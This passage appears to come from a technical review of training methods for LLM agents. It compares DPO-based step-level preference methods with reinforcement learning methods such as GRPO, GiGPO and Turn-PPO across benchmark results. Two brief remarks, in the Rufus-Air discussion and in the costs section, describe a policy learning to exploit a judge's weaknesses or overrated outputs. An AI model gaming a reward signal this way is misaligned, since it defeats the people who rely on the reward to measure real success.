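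3. Discard proposals that have an invalid format or make the same decision as the expert. The likeliest remaining proposal becomes the dispreferred action, and the expert's action is the preferred one. If no proposal remains, skip the step.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss plus 0.5 times the imitation loss on the expert's action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the updated model, for five rounds in all.

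Each round replaces the dispreferred actions, which keeps them close to on-policy, but the preferred actions and the states still come from the expert. The method also presents the same decision in several formats, with different tool names or layouts, so that DPO doesn't train the model to prefer one format. Some versions insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the history.

Chen and Yuille tested the method on τ-bench retail, where an agent uses tools to handle a simulated customer's requests. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate over three random seeds for each of three sizes of Qwen3.5.

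| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 2.1 | 21.7 ± 2.2 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 26.5 ± 3.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 |
| DFT, a modified form of imitation | 25.4 ± 2.8 | 29.8 ± 2.1 | 33.0 ± 3.0 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 20.9 ± 11.8 |
| GRPO | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 1.4 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

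With a 9B model, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the success rate of imitation. It also matched GRPO, since the 1.4-point difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. Each update took 1.6 times as long as an imitation update, while a GRPO update took 13.6 times as long because GRPO has to generate new conversations. These ratios don't account for the number of updates or the resources needed to obtain the expert trajectories.

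ETO's result at 9B is hard to interpret. Chen and Yuille attribute the spread of 11.8 points to the high variance of learning from whole trajectories, but the same method varied by only about two points in the smaller models. DFT closed more than half of the gap between imitation and Agentic-DPO without using any preference pairs.

The ablations used StableToolBench, a test of tool use. These are the 2B model's accuracies on the ordinary prompts and on versions with changes such as renamed tools or added text.

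| Training | Ordinary prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1 | 52.3 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Agentic-DPO without the initial fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agentic-DPO without the imitation loss in step 4 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Agentic-DPO without varied formats | 88.0 | 76.6 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |

Without the initial fine-tuning, the model's output drifted so far from the required format that the software rejected all of it. Without the imitation loss in step 4, the model scored 72.5 after DPO, down from 83.4 after fine-tuning with varied formats. Likelihood displacement could explain the drop, and Chen and Yuille include the imitation loss partly to prevent that displacement.

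The imitation loss may do more than stabilise training. In the paper's analysis of the first update, the two losses push in the same direction, with strengths of 0.5 for imitation and β/2 for DPO. Because β is 0.008, imitation is 125 times stronger, and a further adjustment for action length weakens DPO more. Step 4 also trains only on steps where the model has just proposed an action different from the expert's. Part of the gain could therefore come from extra imitation on difficult steps. The published ablations don't test this by keeping the selected steps and dropping the DPO loss.

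Fresh negatives mattered less for larger models. The 9B model reached its best StableToolBench result after one round, while the 2B model improved for several rounds and then began to overfit. Sampling more than two to four proposals per step added little benefit.

The labels treat any action that differs from the expert's as worse. Suppose the expert finds a customer's account by name and postcode, while the model would search by email address. Both searches may work, but the pair marks the email search as a mistake. Using the model's most likely alternative as the rejected action gives it feedback on errors it would make, but if the model is capable, that alternative is also quite likely to be good.

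Chen and Yuille acknowledge another limit. The pairs cover only states in the expert trajectories, not those the model's own behaviour would lead to. The inserted mistakes help a little, but in the paper's example the wrong tool call just returns an error, so the agent has nothing to undo.

### Labels from a judge, and from search

A judge can compare actions in any state, including states that follow the agent's own mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this with their web research agent by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet score every step and running DPO on the resulting pairs. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.3% at the easiest level. It stayed at 34.6% and 8.3% at the two harder levels, and Li and colleagues attribute this to less accurate scores on complex reasoning.

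Putta and colleagues combine a judge with the outcomes of a tree search. At each web page, the agent proposes several actions and the base model, acting as the judge, ranks them. The search picks one to explore, favouring actions that have succeeded often or that it has rarely tried, and the agent continues to the end of the task. The result updates the average success rate of every action along the way. Each action's value is a weighted average of this success rate and a score based on the base model's ranking. After the search, two actions from the same page form a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

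They trained Llama-3-70B to book tables on the restaurant site OpenTable, with GPT-4V judging whether each booking met the request.

| Training | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| Then DPO on actions, valued by success rate alone | 75.2% |
| Then DPO on actions, valued by success rate and ranking | 81.7% |

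On the booking task, comparing single actions added 3.4 points, and the judge's ranking added another 6.5. On WebShop, the full method beat trajectory-level DPO by only 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues attribute the difference to task length, since a booking took 13.9 steps on average and a WebShop purchase 6.8. But the search also collects different data than ordinary sampling would, so the 3.4-point gain may not come only from better credit assignment.

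Search works only if the agent can return to an earlier page and try something else. This is easy in a simulator but risky on a live website, where the agent may not be able to reverse a payment or unsend an email.

### Labels from further attempts

A developer can estimate an action's value without a judge by finishing the task several times from that point. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called IPR. The agent follows an expert trajectory up to some step and then continues on its own. A model trained only by imitation completes the task five times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's. IPR forms a preference pair if the expert's action leads to a clearly higher average reward and the agent's own attempt also ended with a lower reward than the expert's.

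This pair contains everything the expert and the agent did from that step onwards. It removes the shared history from the comparison but still gives one label to all the later actions.

Estimates from five attempts are also noisy. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, the worse action scores higher in 17% of such comparisons and ties in another 20%. Requiring a minimum difference in score filters out some of these errors. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), whose method periodically refreshes its step-level pairs, points out that training needs only the right order of the two steps, not accurate values for both.

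IPR averaged 69.4 on three agent benchmarks in its original tests with Llama-2-7B, against 66.4 for ETO. In tests by Gao and colleagues, its lead was only 0.3 points. They argue that each step gets too few attempts, and that some actions are valuable only in combination, such as going to a fridge, opening it and taking an apple.

Their hierarchical preference learning (HPL) adds a middle level, in which each response is a short group of actions. It splits expert trajectories into groups, either at fixed points or by using GPT-4o to identify natural subtasks. From the start of each group, a fixed model trained by imitation generates an alternative of the same length. HPL estimates each group's value from five attempts that start where the group ends. The training loss is the sum of an imitation loss and DPO losses on trajectories, steps and groups. Training starts with pairs of short groups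 whose values differ widely, then adds longer groups and pairs closer in value.

| Method | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Model calls to build the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.9 | 0 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 63.5 | 30,000 |
| IPR (from each step onwards) | 63.8 | 750,000 |
| HPL, three groups per trajectory | 65.2 | 207,000 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 66.3 | 213,000 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 | 221,000 |

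The number of calls comes from a smaller model on one of the three benchmarks, and for HPL it covers only the groups. HPL also trains on the other two kinds of pair, so it takes more computation overall than IPR. Removing the group-level loss hurt results more than removing either of the other two DPO losses. In a separate comparison, ordering the training by the gradual schedule raised HPL's average from 65.3 to 67.8.

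Gao and colleagues also give a proof that groups can greatly reduce variance while adding little bias, but the proof doesn't apply to groups as short as theirs. Their formula for the group length depends on a discount factor γ, which they describe as close to 1 in their tasks. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula requires groups of 39 actions. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this to 637. The longest attempts in their experiments had 30 turns.

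### When the label depends on who finishes the task

A deeper problem with these labels is that they can mark an action down for later mistakes, as an example in the HPL paper's appendix shows. The task is to put a clean apple in the fridge. After the agent has cleaned the apple, the fixed model attempts the rest of the task three times. It succeeds twice and fails once, when it tries to put the apple away without opening the fridge. Cleaning the apple therefore gets a value of 0.67, although the failure had nothing to do with the cleaning.

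Mistakes that the data-collecting policy makes after an action can reverse the preference label. Suppose action X leads to success if and only if the agent follows it up correctly, which the data-collecting policy does only 20% of the time. Action Y leads to success 50% of the time, whatever the agent does next. Attempts by the data-collecting policy give X a value of 0.2 and Y a value of 0.5, so the label favours Y. That label is wrong for any model that follows up X correctly more than half the time. More attempts by the same policy wouldn't correct it, because they would only estimate the same two values more precisely.

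Training itself can make the label wrong. Suppose the data-collecting policy is also the reference policy and chooses X and Y equally often. Let β be 0.1, and let the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these values as rewards. Training on pairs that compare follow-ups to X raises the probability of the correct one from 20% to 99.98%. Meanwhile, the pairs that compare X with Y reduce the probability of choosing X from 50% to 5%. X would now almost always succeed, but because it is rarely chosen, the model succeeds only 52% of the time. The optimal policy at the same β chooses X 97% of the time and succeeds 98% of the time.

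In a deterministic environment, whole-trajectory pairs avoid this error because each trajectory includes what the agent actually did next. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, the optimum of training on them doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. Step labels based on another policy's attempts do depend on that policy, so even unlimited pairs would reproduce its weaknesses.

The labels are still useful at first, because Y is the better choice for the data-collecting policy, and switching to it raises the success rate from 35% to 50%. Keeping the labels after the model has improved causes problems. IPR collects new pairs in each round but keeps using the same imitation-trained model to estimate the values. HPL also uses a fixed model, though it would give a group containing both X and the correct follow-up the full value of 1. Tree search corrects some of the error within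 a round because it returns more often to continuations that have succeeded, which raises the average for X.

An expert's choice can be wrong in the opposite direction. An expert who always follows up X correctly would choose X, but a model that manages the follow-up only 20% of the time does better with Y. Agentic-DPO would still train that model to prefer X, but it also trains the model on the expert's next action, so the label may become right as the model learns the follow-up.

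Li and colleagues combine suggestions from an expert model with attempts by the current model. For each step of a failed attempt by the agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them along with the original. If the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65, the agent takes the alternative and finishes the task itself. The two actions become a preference pair only if this attempt succeeds. A second round repeats the process with the updated agent, so the values no longer depend on an outdated model.

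On GAIA, the method raised accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5%, compared with 44.6% for IPR and 38.9% for ETO. Without the check that the agent could succeed, accuracy was 43.6%, despite six times as many pairs. Without the judge's scores, it was 48.5%, but this took three times as many pairs. Accuracy was highest when the pairs combined the expert's successes with the agent's failures. It was 46.6% when the expert supplied both actions and 42.7% when the agent did. The test had only 103 questions, so a difference of one point is about one question.

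A single success is weak evidence that an action is better. Suppose the agent chose Y and failed, and all five of the expert's suggestions are X. An agent that follows up X correctly 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If it does, and the judge's scores allow it, the pair will favour X even if Y is the better choice for this agent. Repeating both actions many times would give a more reliable label, but it would require the large number of attempts that makes IPR compute-intensive.

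## Offline preference training and reinforcement learning on agent tasks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on attempts by the current policy, so the training data includes the states that the policy's latest mistakes lead to. It can also use the size of a reward, not only which attempt scored higher, and some methods estimate how good each step was.

Training on fresh attempts also reduces the errors caused by chance outcomes. In the earlier task, where action A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, DPO on whole trajectories made A 58 times as likely as B, when the right ratio was 2.7. Reinforcement learning updates follow each action's average reward, so with the same KL penalty the ratio settles at 2.7. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, here about 0.49, which roughly doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty and raises the ratio to about 7.6 in large groups.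 Small groups lose more information about the size of reward differences. With only two attempts, the division turns any difference in reward into +1 and −1, so GRPO keeps only the order, as DPO does.

Reinforcement learning may also widen the range of tasks an agent can solve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained with GRPO, PPO or a step-level method continue to outperform their base models as the number of attempts per task grows. In the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the advantage of preference-trained models disappeared by about 16 attempts. The tasks and models in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison of reinforcement learning and preference training.

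### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, based on how the attempt's final reward compares with the rest of its group. If a successful attempt includes a redundant search, as in an example from *T2SPO*, GRPO reinforces the search as strongly as the purchase. When an attempt fails, GRPO also makes its correct steps less likely, as with an agent described in *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) that finds the right item and selects the right colour but never clicks "Buy Now".

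Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes extra weight. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success gets only 1 if half the attempts succeed. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that this can make training unstable on long tasks, where lopsided groups are common. Groups with identical rewards still add nothing to training. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *RC-GRPO* that thorough fine-tuning on expert solutions makes these groups more common, because the agent's attempts become more alike.

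One response is to improve the attempts without changing how they are scored. In the puzzle game Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can make success impossible, so the rest of the attempt is wasted. Djuhera and colleagues' method samples several actions at each turn during training and continues from the most promising ones. It raised success rates by up to 15 percentage points, but one version with typical settings needed about twice as many environment steps. The method also needs some signal of progress before the task ends.

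### Giving each step its own score

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, scores individual actions using the attempts that GRPO has already collected. Agents often return to the same web page or room, so GiGPO groups all the actions taken in an identical state and compares their returns. Each action's return is the final reward, discounted for every step between the action and the reward. GiGPO adds the resulting step advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

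In their WebShop example, one agent opens the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another clicks "Next Page" and eventually fails. The table shows the calculation for this case, assuming a discount of 0.9 per step and omitting division by the standard deviation.

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Advantage of the attempt | Total |
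|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Second item (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −1.04 |

GRPO would give the two items the same advantage. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but only because the wrong click delayed the reward, and it still reinforces that click. The ranking becomes sharper when more attempts pass through the same page.

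These values come from what the current policy does next, and each update replaces them. GiGPO therefore avoids one weakness of step-level preference pairs, whose labels can reflect the mistakes of an outdated policy. The extra calculation takes about half a second in an iteration of six minutes. (The paper puts this at under 0.002% of training time, but its own timings give about 0.15%.)

The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three runs. T2SPO is a later method that estimates progress from past successes.

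| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| T2SPO | 74.7 | 73.7 | 83.6 | 75.8 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points, but it relies on repeated states. Two agents can reach the same page with different histories, so a difference in outcome may have nothing to do with the action they take there. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared only steps whose recent histories also matched. In their training runs, this left 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps with no signal from the comparison. They filled the gaps by estimating whether each action led to a more promising state. Their method succeeded on 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared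 with 87.8% for the best method they reran, and on 71.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 67.6%.

T2SPO can credit individual actions without needing identical states. It labels each state in past successful attempts with the number of turns that remained, and a frozen prediction model uses these examples to estimate how many turns a new attempt needs to succeed. An action that cuts the estimate from six turns to four earns credit. Because the examples include only successes, the prediction model can give a low estimate for a state from which success is no longer possible. The results are mixed. On ALFWorld with the small model, T2SPO beat GRPO by 1.9 points, but its own success rate varied by 10 points between runs. The baseline results come from the GiGPO paper, so the comparison doesn't use matched runs. The comparison also leaves out a version of GiGPO that scored 75.2% on WebShop with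 the 7B model, almost the same as T2SPO.

A value function is the more general solution, because it can score a state that the agent has never visited. PPO normally trains one to predict the reward after every token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this suits agents badly, because the context usually grows by one token at a time but jumps by a whole web page when the environment replies. Their value function makes one prediction per turn, after the environment's reply, and PPO treats the agent's whole response as a single action. If the expected reward is 0.3 before a search and 0.6 after its results arrive, the search gets an advantage of about 0.3, even if the agent later fails. Some of that rise may come from lucky search results, but this averages out over many attempts.

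Treating each turn, rather than each token, as a step also makes discounting practical. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its value, while a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 0.004% if each token is a step.

GRPO training collapsed in three of the five set-ups that Li and colleagues tested, including both Sokoban models, while Turn-PPO stayed stable in all five. On Sokoban, Turn-PPO earned average rewards of 2.29 and 3.74, against 1.93 and 2.90 for ordinary PPO. On WebShop, where GRPO was stable with two models, Turn-PPO improved on it by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues tried removing the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty and using more varied tasks, but none of these prevented the collapses. They attribute the collapses to GRPO's shared advantage and noisy estimates. However, Feng and colleagues trained GRPO on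 WebShop successfully, and in their tests with the smallest model PPO did far worse than GRPO, so a value function doesn't guarantee better results than a cruder score from a group of attempts.

### OffSeeker: a research agent trained offline

OffSeeker shows how far an agent can get without any of this. Researchers at Fudan University and Tencent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 33,000 research trajectories from stronger models. They then ran DPO on the 21,000 pairs described earlier, which match the fine-tuned agent's best attempts with its worst. A language model had scored the attempts for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality.

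The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained by online reinforcement learning, using figures collected in the *OffSeeker* paper. All six benchmarks test research or difficult question answering, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

| Agent and last training stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, imitation | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
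| OffSeeker-8B, DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepDive-9B, imitation | | 15.7 | 5.6 | | 35.0 | |
| DeepDive-9B, online | | 15.1 | 6.3 | | 38.0 | |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, imitation | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | | |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | | |

DPO improved every score, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain, on GAIA, is about four more correct answers out of 103. OffSeeker and WebExplorer each score higher on three benchmarks and have almost the same average, which supports the claim that a small agent can be competitive without online training. However, OffSeeker already had most of its ability after imitation, and the two agents learned from different demonstrations.

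Agents with scores from before and after online training provide better evidence about the last stage. Online training raised DeepDive's score by about one point on average and WebSailor-v2's by 10.4 points over four benchmarks. On the same four benchmarks, DPO raised OffSeeker's score by 2.7 points. WebSailor-v2 is a larger model trained on different data, so part of the difference may not come from the algorithm. Still, these figures don't support the paper's broader message that strong research agents can do without online reinforcement learning.

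OffSeeker also provides little evidence about pairs from other models, because its data were on-policy at the first update. Its preferred and dispreferred attempts share the same tendencies and include states reached through its own errors. Pairs that match an expert with a weaker agent lack both advantages. However, the method doesn't collect fresh attempts after the policy starts to change. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO from a similar start achieved about half the gain of DPO with occasionally refreshed data. The paper doesn't test a second batch of attempts from the improved OffSeeker, which would be an obvious next step.

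It is unclear how stale the pairs became. The developers describe a single pass over the 21,000 pairs, which takes about 41 updates in batches of 512. But they also say they took the final model from step 200, which would require nearly five passes.

### What developers do

Recent technical reports mostly place DPO before reinforcement learning or leave it out.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Place of DPO |
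|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 reasoning models (2025) | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Second stage |
| Limite 1B (2026) | Distillation, DPO, then reinforcement learning and short rounds of fine-tuning | Second stage |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | Fine-tuning, then seven stages of reinforcement learning | None |
| Beam (2026) | Separate agentic and alignment experts, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then a merger by distillation | None |

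*Limite 1B* (2026) describes its DPO run as short, and its order of training stages is closest to that of Olmo 3, whose developers found that DPO and reinforcement learning worked best together. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the agentic expert gets only brief fine-tuning, to learn the format of tool calls and some initial reasoning habits. Large-scale reinforcement learning then develops its skills in coding, terminal use, web search and other long tasks.

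*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account. The model, developed at Amazon, first learns from 9 million examples, nearly half of them for agent tasks. Reinforcement learning then covers reasoning, coding and following instructions, followed by separate stages for general tool use, agentic coding and web search. The last stage is RLHF, which optimises a judge's open-ended preferences. The order mostly reflects how easily the policy could exploit each reward. Stages with rewards that a program can check tend to come early, and RLHF comes last so that the policy has less time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

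The gains per stage show how much reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already seen many demonstrations.

| Agentic stage | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| General tool use | τ²-bench retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
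| Web search | Seal-0 | 48.6 | 54.0 |

Before its agentic coding stage, the model already scored 15 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than GLM-4.5-Air, another developer's finished model built on the same base. That stage added two points, but the final model had lost them and scored 65.6. Reinforcement learning trains the agentic skills in this recipe, but fine-tuning and the earlier stages account for much of the result. Chang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning refines broad abilities that fine-tuning has established.

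*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for agents and for reasoning tasks with checkable answers, because it works well for shaping taste but poorly for improving correctness. Similarly, in a small shopping-agent project described in *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), a stage of KTO left the score at 32 of 75 problems. Reinforcement learning wasn't an easy alternative, since the average reward in one GRPO variant did not rise over the first ten steps.

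These recipes show what developers chose, but none includes a controlled comparison that tests DPO in place of the agentic reinforcement learning stages, using the same data and computation.

### Costs, risks and missing checks

Online training costs more mainly because the agent has to keep attempting tasks during training. OffSeeker tested GRPO on a similar 8-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts at each of 128 questions per update. Fifty updates, at 20 to 30 minutes each, took 17 to 25 hours on 64 processors, and the 51,200 attempts incurred about $350 in search fees. Renting the processors would probably cost more than the searches. Bursts of requests also risked exceeding the search service's limits.

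The same paper lists OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but this counts only calls during online training. A stronger agent made an average of 11.2 tool calls on each of OffSeeker's questions. At that rate, the 33,000 demonstrations alone involved about 370,000 calls, which would cost $370 at the price of a search. The total for the whole dataset must be higher, because the developers discarded many trajectories and collected further attempts for the preference pairs. The saving comes from reusing the data. The developers could try different learning rates on it, and other groups can train on it too, while every new GRPO run needs new attempts.

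Agentic-DPO matched GRPO on customer service tasks. It can save more because the agent proposes actions without carrying them out, but it needs expert trajectories.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make bad payments or delete the wrong files before it learns to avoid them, so online training on tasks with these risks needs a sandbox or a simulator. GRPO also needs to restart each task from the same state. PPO with a value function can learn from a single attempt per task, as Turn-PPO did on WebShop, so it is easier to use where exact resets are impossible. Offline training removes the risk of harmful actions only if the data already exist. With OffSeeker's approach, the agent still has to act to produce the preference pairs, though developers can supervise one batch of attempts more closely than a continuous stream.

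Where no program can check for success, both approaches depend on people or a judge model. Offline training needs each label only once, so a developer can use human experts or a slow, careful model. Online training needs judgements throughout, and the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. The policy can't do this with fixed labels, but those labels also can't correct bad behaviour that appears only after training begins.

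### Choosing a method for a task

Reinforcement learning is a reasonable choice when a program can check success, the environment is easy to reset and the agent already succeeds some of the time. Coding in a sandbox and mathematics with tools usually meet these conditions. GRPO is a sensible baseline. GiGPO adds almost no overhead if attempts often return to the same states, as in household simulators and small websites. On the open web, where states repeat exactly less often, a value function or an estimate of progress is more useful.

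If an agent almost always fails, its training should start with expert demonstrations. These can be used for imitation, for preference pairs that match the agent's failures with the expert's successes, or for comparisons at individual steps of the demonstrations. Any of these methods can raise the success rate enough to give later reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

Offline preference training makes most sense when attempts are slow or expensive but a judge can rank them reliably, as in web research. The agent should generate the attempts itself if it is good enough, and collecting a new batch after each round of DPO would keep the pairs from becoming too outdated. For irreversible decisions, such as real payments, records of past cases are a safer source than new experiments. These records are off-policy, so the trained agent still needs testing in simulation, or with a person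 approving its actions, before it acts alone.

In conversations with users, preferences measure tone, clarity and helpfulness directly, and DPO can learn from them with little compute. But if the label records only whether a conversation ended well, DPO can credit the agent for a good outcome that came from how the user happened to reply. Reinforcement learning with a simulated user averages over this variation, provided the simulated user behaves enough like real people. Without such a simulator, it is better to have annotators compare two replies to the same conversation, judging each by what the agent knew at the time.
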